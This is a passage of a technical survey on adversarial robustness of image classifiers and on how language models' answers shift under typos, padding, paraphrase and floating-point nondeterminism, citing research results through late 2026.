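Many generalisation bounds are uniform, meaning that they hold for every model in a set at once. Von Berg and colleagues recount Nagarajan and Kolter's argument that such bounds can be vacuous for large networks because training leaves small irregularities in the learned function. Suppose each trained network makes errors in small pockets that cover 1% of inputs, in places that depend on its training data. For any one network, there may be an ordinary-looking sample that falls entirely within its pockets, where its error rate is 100%. A bound that covers every pairing of a network with an ordinary-looking sample then has to allow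 a gap of 99 percentage points, even though each network's error is only about one point higher on new data than on its own training data. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether this problem also affects their own uniform bounds.

### Measuring steepness against the margin

The simplest objection to using the Lipschitz constant alone is that rescaling the scores changes it without changing any label. We could even divide the scores of Newhouse and colleagues' transformer by 10^264. Its constant would then be at most 1, and it would still rank the same word first every time, so its accuracy would stay at 39.4%. (Its probabilities would become almost equal, so it would be useless for anything that depends on its confidence.)

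Defenders of the smoothness view reply that the constant has to be compared with the margin, as it is in the safe radius. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so it doesn't change von Berg and colleagues' average safe radius. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the average safe radius tracked test accuracy, but the size of the weights did not.

They also cite Jiang and colleagues' finding that margins were among the few quantities that correlated consistently with generalisation. But Jiang and colleagues measured the score margin, which can be large even when the decision boundary is close to the input, so the finding isn't direct evidence about input margins.

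Dividing by the margin doesn't fix every measure. When Zhang and Louis divided the path norm by the margin, the result fluctuated widely, about as much as the path norm itself. The path norm is calculated from the weights and may be far from the network's actual steepness. The average safe radius has a similar weakness in practice, because calculating it for a deep network requires an estimate of L, and a loose estimate could change the ranking of the networks.

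Margins are also comparable only between models that fit their training data about equally well. Otherwise a constant predictor would rank above every network in these experiments, because its safe radius is unlimited. Von Berg and colleagues avoided this by training all their networks to at least 99% training accuracy.

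## Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Making a model extremely robust can reduce its accuracy, since a constant predictor never changes its answer but is usually wrong. Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy at the small distances people test, but in practice it does. The best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of the unaltered photographs correctly (its clean accuracy), and 75.3% when an attack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight grey levels (its robust accuracy).

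### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with mean η · y and standard deviation 1. If η is 3/√d, then with 10,000 weak features η is 0.03, and the sign of each weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

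As in the earlier example of cats and dogs, the average of many weak features is much more reliable. Here its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can change the mean of each weak feature from +η to −η. The sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

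Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help. Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 but weak features that look like those of class −1. Without an attack, 5% of class −1 inputs look like this, but under the attack, 95% of class +1 inputs do. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so if it answers +1 to be robust, it misclassifies the unattacked class −1 inputs. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data can't change this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

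### Why separated classes remove the conflict

The attack succeeds in this task because it can make an input of one class look like an ordinary input of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, point out that this cannot happen if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of the positive class, let D₋(x) be the same for the negative class, and define

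f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2r.

At any input of the positive class, D₊ is 0 and D₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. At any input of the negative class, f is at most −1. The sign of f is therefore correct for every input. If we move an input by a distance s, D₊ and D₋ each change by at most s, so f changes by at most 2s/(2r) = s/r. If s is less than r, this change is less than 1, so the sign stays the same. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r.

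Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of size ε requires the classes to be at least 2ε apart.

| Data set | Closest pair of training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual ε |
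|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All four collections pass once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed from the last two. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledge that the theorem covers all possible inputs and they measured only a sample, but argue that closer pairs must at least be too rare to appear in test sets.

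This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sample with many dimensions can appear well separated even when the classes overlap. For example, if we draw 60,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with 10,000 weak features each, any two with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The sample therefore passes the separation test, which requires a difference of only 0.12. Yet a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task can have at most 19% robust accuracy on new inputs.

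Even if the classes are separated, training may not find the robust classifier. Calculating f requires the distance to every possible member of each class, but a learner has only the training examples. If we use distances to those instead, we get the nearest-neighbour rule. Even with separated classes, a new cat image may be far from every training cat, so the nearest training image may be a dog. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks to show that a network can represent an accurate and robust classifier, but training one from ordinary data is a separate problem.

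### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging altered version that a quick search can find. For CIFAR-10, with the step sizes that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it works as follows:

1. Add a random change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value.
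2. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

The search in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent. It is a more thorough version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. With projected gradient descent, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

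TRADES is a variant that Zhang and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their example of the alternating stripes. It minimises

loss on the unaltered image + β · (largest disagreement between the predictions for the altered and unaltered images).

For each image, training searches for the permitted change that most alters the predicted probabilities. It then adjusts the weights to lower the whole sum. The first term penalises natural error, and the second is a proxy for boundary error. The second term does not depend on the correct label, so a constant predictor would reduce it to zero, and only the first term discourages this. The developer chooses β, and a larger value puts more weight on robustness.

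Neither method guarantees robustness, because the search may miss the worst change. Tests of robust accuracy have the same weakness. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks, and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight. Some networks resist attacks only because their gradients do not point towards nearby errors, a problem known as gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES can cause gradient masking under certain settings.

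### Networks with a guarantee

#### Constraining the layers

A Lipschitz-constrained network comes with a proof of robustness. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's is too. For ordinary networks, this product greatly overstates the true constant. Designers avoid the overstatement by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any lengths.

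*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. One is to add a penalty to the loss, but the matrix then usually ends up only close to orthogonal. Another is to calculate the matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. For example, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. An optimiser can also start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

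With L = 1, the safe radius is the score margin divided by √2. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still have tiny margins, so training also has to enlarge them. A common method subtracts √2 · ε from the right class's score before calculating the loss, which trains the network to score that class above the others by more than that amount. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A constrained network has a margin of only about 0.34, but its label is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24.

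The guarantee holds only if the calculation behind it is correct. One popular method approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and makes the safe radius too large. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published program for certifying networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST's test images, although attacks could still fool the network within the certified distance.

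#### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for any existing classifier, however steep it is. It makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, the returned label cannot change within a distance of

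σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

The reasoning resembles Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise. Suppose the classifier gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies. Moving the input by a distance s lowers that share the most if the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. The share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half while s is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, moving the input by 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 90.8% at worst, so the top label still wins the vote. Brau and colleagues point out that this is another Lipschitz constraint, since Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

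Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee is statistical. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this kind of limit on MNIST. With σ = 0.25, basic smoothing certified 69.0% of the digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, it certified 70.6% at a radius of 1 and none at 1.75.

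More noise allows larger radii but makes the input harder to recognise. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) takes this approach on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary photographs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models outperform its own method on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long.

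### Accuracy in late 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label will not change if the image is altered by up to a stated distance. The first three rows of the table come from Bunzel. The last two come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose networks use orthogonal matrices and have up to two billion parameters.

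| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best clean accuracy of any classifier | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Clean accuracy after robust training | 93.6% | 77.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 75.3% | 46.7% |
| Clean accuracy of LipNeXt | 92.7% | 57.0% |
| Certified accuracy of LipNeXt at 36/255 | 81.7% | 41.2% |

For CIFAR-10, the second and third rows describe the single most robust network. For ImageNet, 77.9% is the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks. The 46.7% is the average robust accuracy of all 30 networks that Bunzel lists, so the most robust ones score higher. The attacks on ImageNet may change each pixel value by at most 4/255.

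The certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 is higher than the robust accuracy because it covers much smaller changes. A certified radius of 36/255 is a straight-line distance of 0.14, while an attack that changes all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, about 12 times as far. For a certified radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network. Its certified accuracy was 22.4%. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points lower than that of the same design trained for the smaller radius.

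Some of the gap in clean accuracy arises because robust networks often use older designs, so Bunzel compared each one with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Across all the data sets, only two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. Newer methods still reduce clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better robustness with a modest fall in clean accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off.

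Each of these scores also covers only one kind of small change. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Accuracy was below random guessing when measured by the worst result over all the attacks.

### Too little data

Robust classification can require more data than ordinary classification even when the two goals don't conflict. Yang and colleagues credit Schmidt and colleagues with a linear example of this. To see why it happens, suppose a variant of the task above has 10,000 features, each with mean 0.1 · y and standard deviation 1. An attacker can shift each feature by 0.05, which is too little to make one class look like the other. A simple learner weights each feature by its average product with the label over the training examples.

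With 10 training examples, this classifier is 99.9% accurate on ordinary new inputs but only about 16% accurate under attack. With 100 examples, it is at least 99.8% accurate in both cases. With few examples, most of each weight is noise. The resulting errors largely cancel on an ordinary input, but the attacker can exploit every weight at once.

Real networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Training therefore found a function that was accurate and robust on the training images, but the robustness did not carry over to new ones. More and colleagues describe a related problem, robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training data but makes the network less robust on new data.

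In the same experiment, the network's average steepness around test images was 426 after ordinary training and 26 after adversarial training, but the gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images grew from 6 to 16 points. This casts some doubt on the view that smoothness makes generalisation possible. At least with this method, making a network smoother near its training images doesn't guarantee that it generalises better.

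Extra training data helps. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging a CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. After they added synthetic images to the training data, the larger network reached 88.2% clean and 54.9% certified accuracy. Doubling the network's size then raised these figures to 92.7% and 55.8%. The law of robustness gives one reason to expect that larger networks can be smoother. But Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

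More data may not close the gap in clean accuracy, because ordinary classifiers benefit from it too. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate than ordinary ones. This fits their theory that robust networks have to give up weak features, which ordinary networks can use more effectively with more data.

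### The training method

If changing only the training method improves both clean and robust accuracy, the earlier network had not reached an unavoidable trade-off between them. Yang and colleagues achieved this with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in clean accuracy narrowed but did not close, since an ordinary network trained with dropout reached 96.7%.

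Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had also used their computing budgets inefficiently, training networks that were too large on too few images. With the same budget as the previous leading method, they trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about one percentage point higher. These results show that imperfect methods account for some of the gap, but they don't show how much would remain with a perfect method.

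### Changes that alter the right label

Part of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from scoring attacked images against their original labels, which may no longer be right. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong after an attack altered them. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered images. The team judged an image invalid unless at least two of the four, or one confident person, gave it the original label.

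By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. For example, a picture of a deer might now look like a bird. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Changed labels therefore account for 28% of its failures under attack, and the other 72% are still mistakes. The estimate is rough because only three people judged the images and the validity rule is somewhat arbitrary.

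This result also shows a limit of the separation measurements, which cover only images in the data set. The closest CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels are 54 grey levels apart in at least one pixel value, yet changing a photograph by eight levels can change the label people would give it.

Alterations that change an image's correct label can't explain the loss of clean accuracy. If an altered photograph of a deer looks like a bird, but no natural photograph looks like the altered image, a classifier can label it "deer" without losing any accuracy on natural photographs. That answer also counts as correct in the robustness score, although people would say it is wrong. This is the excessive invariance that robust training can encourage. To avoid rewarding it, benchmark designers would have to check the label of each altered image.

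Human judgement may be a poor guide to what robust networks have learned. Tsipras and colleagues found that the features robust networks use match human perception better than those of ordinary networks. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, argues that a robust network need not categorise images as people do.

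### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much larger networks and data sets could improve robustness. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss here combines clean and robust performance, as in TRADES. E is the part that remains however large N and D become, and the fit allows B and E to depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

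They used the fit to train a network with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. The previous record for robust accuracy was about 71%. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10^21 for their best network.

They estimate that people would also get about 90% of the attacked images right, assuming that people correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. The match is suggestive, but the formula's prediction extrapolates to about a billion times more computing than anyone had used. The prediction also assumes the same kind of network and training, so a better method could change it.

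Later progress has been modest. In Bunzel's comparison, a network by Amini and colleagues reaches 75.3%, which is 1.6 points higher. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% as the state of the art.

### What would settle the question

A single classifier could prove that the remaining gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. It would need about 99.5% clean accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy on new photographs, excluding altered images whose correct label had changed. A robustness certificate would be more convincing than resistance to known attacks, since a stronger attack might find errors that those attacks missed.

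To prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, one would have to show that permitted changes can often make ordinary images of one class indistinguishable from ordinary images of another, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Failing to build a classifier that is both accurate and robust would not be enough. Yang and colleagues cite studies that looked for such overlap in standard data sets and found none at the usual perturbation sizes. But a finite sample can hide the overlap, so a proof would need to use the probabilities of all possible images, which nobody knows for natural photographs. For an image generator whose probabilities are known, one could in principle calculate the highest clean accuracy that any classifier can combine with a given robust accuracy, and then compare trained networks with that limit.

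## How language models respond to small changes in a prompt

Most small changes to a prompt, the text that a person gives a language model, are accidental. People make typos, paste in stray spaces and ask the same question in different words. These changes sometimes alter the model's answer even though the right answer stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity disappears as models get larger and reason for longer before they answer.

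### From continuous scores to jumps in text

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network uses these vectors to compute a score for every token that could come next, then turns the scores into probabilities. Both steps are continuous, so a small enough change in the vectors hardly changes the probabilities.

But a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest possible edit changes one character, and even that can split a word into different tokens with quite different vectors. Continuity therefore puts no limit on how much the probabilities can differ between two prompts. The experiments on Boolean sensitivity showed that transformers tend to learn functions whose output stays the same under most single-bit flips, but a small edit to a particular prompt may still change the probabilities a lot.

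The model also has to pick one token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable one, which makes the model a classifier with a decision boundary. If it gives "safe" a probability of 40.1% and "fine" 40.0%, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice.

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next step. If a small change in the prompt changes one choice, the model continues from a different text, and the two versions can drift further apart. If each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 200-token answer will come out unchanged 98% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning will come out unchanged only 37% of the time. The model can still reach the same conclusion in different words.

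### Identical prompts, different rounding

A language model's output can change even if the prompt doesn't. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then add 1, we get 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078, but if we start from 1 and add the same two numbers one at a time, each result rounds to 1.

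The order of addition varies because servers process many people's prompts together, and the software divides up long sums differently depending on how many prompts it is handling. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives this explanation and rejects the common one, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A graphics processor that repeats the same multiplication gets exactly the same result every time. Developers can keep the order fixed, but doing so slows processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%.

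In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of prompts processed together. One model, a version of Qwen trained to reason at length, was tested on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For a Qwen model of similar size that doesn't reason at length, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both kinds of variation disappeared on this test.

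Nine points corresponds to fewer than three of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, although answers that changed in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, with the same input. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two words' scores, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to the next number could account for the flip. A wider gap between the top two scores would have prevented it, but a smoother response to changes in the input would not, because the input didn't change.

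### Altered prompts with the same right answer

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of published tests in ways that should leave the right answers unchanged. They added typos, deleted minor words such as "the", inserted spaces, and split and merged words. They also padded prompts with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end, added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrased the questions.

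These changes are small in that they leave the task the same, but some involve many edits. The standard typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelt. Romanou and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with altered words, and it flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 is from Anthropic and GPT-5 is from OpenAI. The others are open models, with sizes given in billions of parameters (B).

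| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Altered words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
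| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues found the largest loss when they put quotation marks around prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, and to 10.7% when the prompt also included worked examples. The scoring program counted only an option letter inside a specified tag. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. That failure matters to anyone who relies on the output, but it doesn't show that the quotation marks changed which answer the model treated as correct.

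Claude Opus 4.5's score fell most when the prompt had extra spaces, and GPT-5's fell most when the prompt had typos. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its figures are a lower bound on what it can do. The estimates are also rough, and the loss of 9.3 points could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17, depending on which tests one includes.

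#### Difficult questions and sensitive questions

Average accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model fails the same questions every time. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of its results. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given version of the prompt, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

variance of Y = (variance between questions) + (average variance within a question).

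The first part is how much the average of Y over all versions of a question differs between questions. It measures how much harder some questions are than others for that model. The second part measures how often the model gets a question right in one version and wrong in another.

Suppose a test has four questions. The model always gets one right, always gets one wrong, and gets each of the other two right in half of the prompt versions. Its accuracy is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.125 lies between questions and 0.125 within them. A model that always got two questions right and the other two wrong would have the same accuracy, but all of its variance would lie between questions.

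In most of the open models, about half of the variance lay within questions. The share was lower in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but still more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits on the effect of the altered prompts. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any change in an answer caused by rounding or random sampling counts as an effect of the prompt. The shares also depend on the choice of alterations, since harsher ones would increase the variance within questions.

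Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single phrasing is rarely the best or worst for every example, so finding the best phrasing and always using it wouldn't work well. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular examples.

#### Rankings and computer code

People often use test scores to choose between models, so it matters whether small changes affect all models equally. When Romanou and colleagues applied a single kind of alteration, the ranking of six open models changed in 63% of cases. Many of these changes in ranking were slight. Identical rankings have a rank correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers it to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, about what one or two such swaps would produce. Line breaks at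 each end of the prompt gave an average of 0.63, so several models must have changed places. The comparison did not include Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

Altered words did the most damage when the task was to write computer code. Qwen3 32B solved 37.2% of the original problems but only 0.9% after the alterations. It tended to copy the alterations into its code, for instance by writing "numbe r" instead of "number". Its output, like its input, had changed only slightly, but a program with a broken name doesn't run. The output changed too smoothly for the task, as it does when molecular models predict similar potencies on both sides of an activity cliff.

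### Do larger models jump less?

In the table, larger models in the same series lose slightly less accuracy when words are altered. Qwen3's accuracy loss falls from 9.3 to 7.5 points as the model grows eightfold. Its sensitivity to padding has no consistent relation to size, because the 8B model is much more sensitive than either the smaller or the larger one. Older evidence is less favourable to larger models. Sadrieh cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that in the Llama 2 chat models, the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion.

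The best evidence that scale helps comes from a study of 50 open models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at how models combine the words of a question, as well as at their answers. They hid different sets of words and recorded the model's score for the right answer each time. For a pair of words such as "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, the interaction is

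score with both − score with only "green" − score with only "hand" + score with neither.

If the four scores are 3, 1, 1 and 0.5, the interaction is 1.5, which is the part of the score that appears only when both words are present. One can calculate interactions among larger sets of words in a similar way.

Qin and colleagues then made minor changes to the template around the question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". For each sizeable interaction, they divided the change by the average of its sizes before and after, which gives a number from 0 to 2. Within each series of models, the average of these numbers was lower for models with more parameters. It was also lower for models fine-tuned to follow instructions and for prompts that contained worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than models that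 use all their parts for every token. The results were similar for open-ended questions and for paraphrased prompts.

Even the least sensitive model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.27, which requires an interaction to grow or shrink about 4.5-fold. The measure can be high even when the answer is stable. In individual cases where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the sizeable interactions still reversed their sign or changed at least twofold. Models with lower scores gave the same answer across templates more often, so the measure is somewhat related to what users see. But it doesn't measure how often a larger model's answer changes.

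The two studies also have different results for worked examples. In Brittlebench, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points without worked examples and by 27.3 points with them. Examples may help a model ignore a template's format without protecting it from every kind of stray character.

The evidence suggests that larger models in a series are usually steadier, but these results show no sign that the jumps vanish at some size. Changing the training method may help more. Developers often train a model on several phrasings of each instruction, and Sadrieh found that for 57% of the model's weights, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these pushes, so they partly cancel. Sadrieh instead kept only the pushes that agreed with the majority direction for each weight. In models where training could adjust every weight, this nearly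 halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

### Distances inside the network

Edit distance is a poor guide to how far a change moves the vectors inside a model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured distance at each layer of the network instead. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that represent two prompts with the same meaning at some layer, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the right next token. If h₁ is close to h₀, the change in log p is approximately the gradient of log p at h₀ (its slope in every direction) multiplied by the difference between the vectors. Its size is therefore at most about

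‖gradient at h₀‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

For example, if the gradient has size 0.02 and the vectors are 70 apart, the product is 1.4. The probability could then rise or fall by a factor of about 4 (e^1.4), so a token with a probability of 20% might end up anywhere between 5% and 80%.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most about 4 billion parameters each. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but its product with the distance still increased. In an image classifier, however, images of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt because the models don't gather prompts with the same meaning into clusters.

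The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. If later layers of the language model produce longer vectors, the distances grow even if the directions stay equally close. The product is a better measure, because multiplying all the vectors by ten divides the gradient by ten and leaves the product the same.

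Typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation, since a typo can break a word into unfamiliar tokens while a paraphrase keeps most words intact. This fits the Brittlebench results, where most models lost far more accuracy from altered words than from paraphrases. Within each series, models with a larger average product also tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

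However, the product is not a true upper limit, because it uses the slope at only one point. For the steep S-curve used earlier, 1/(1 + exp(−1000x)), the slope at x = −0.01 is about 0.045, so the first-order estimate for a move to x = 0.01 is a change of 0.0009. The actual change is almost 1. A distance of 70 may be far too large for a reliable estimate. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the first-order approximation introduces errors and that they considered only a single next token, so their analysis doesn't cover longer outputs.

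A guarantee would require knowing the steepest slope anywhere between the two vectors. The experiments with enforced Lipschitz bounds showed that provable limits on this slope are far too loose to help with transformers of ordinary accuracy. A large product doesn't prove that the output changes much either, because two vectors can be far apart in directions that have no effect on the next token.

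### Families of nearly identical tasks

By late 2026 the best models answered easy questions correctly almost every time, so a single attempt was a poor measure of their reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 families of four simple tasks. In one family, the model must name the colours of certain letters in a picture of words, and both the words and the rule for choosing letters differ between tasks. These changes can alter the right answer, unlike those in Brittlebench, but all four tasks in a family test the same skill and are, as far as the designers could arrange, equally difficult.

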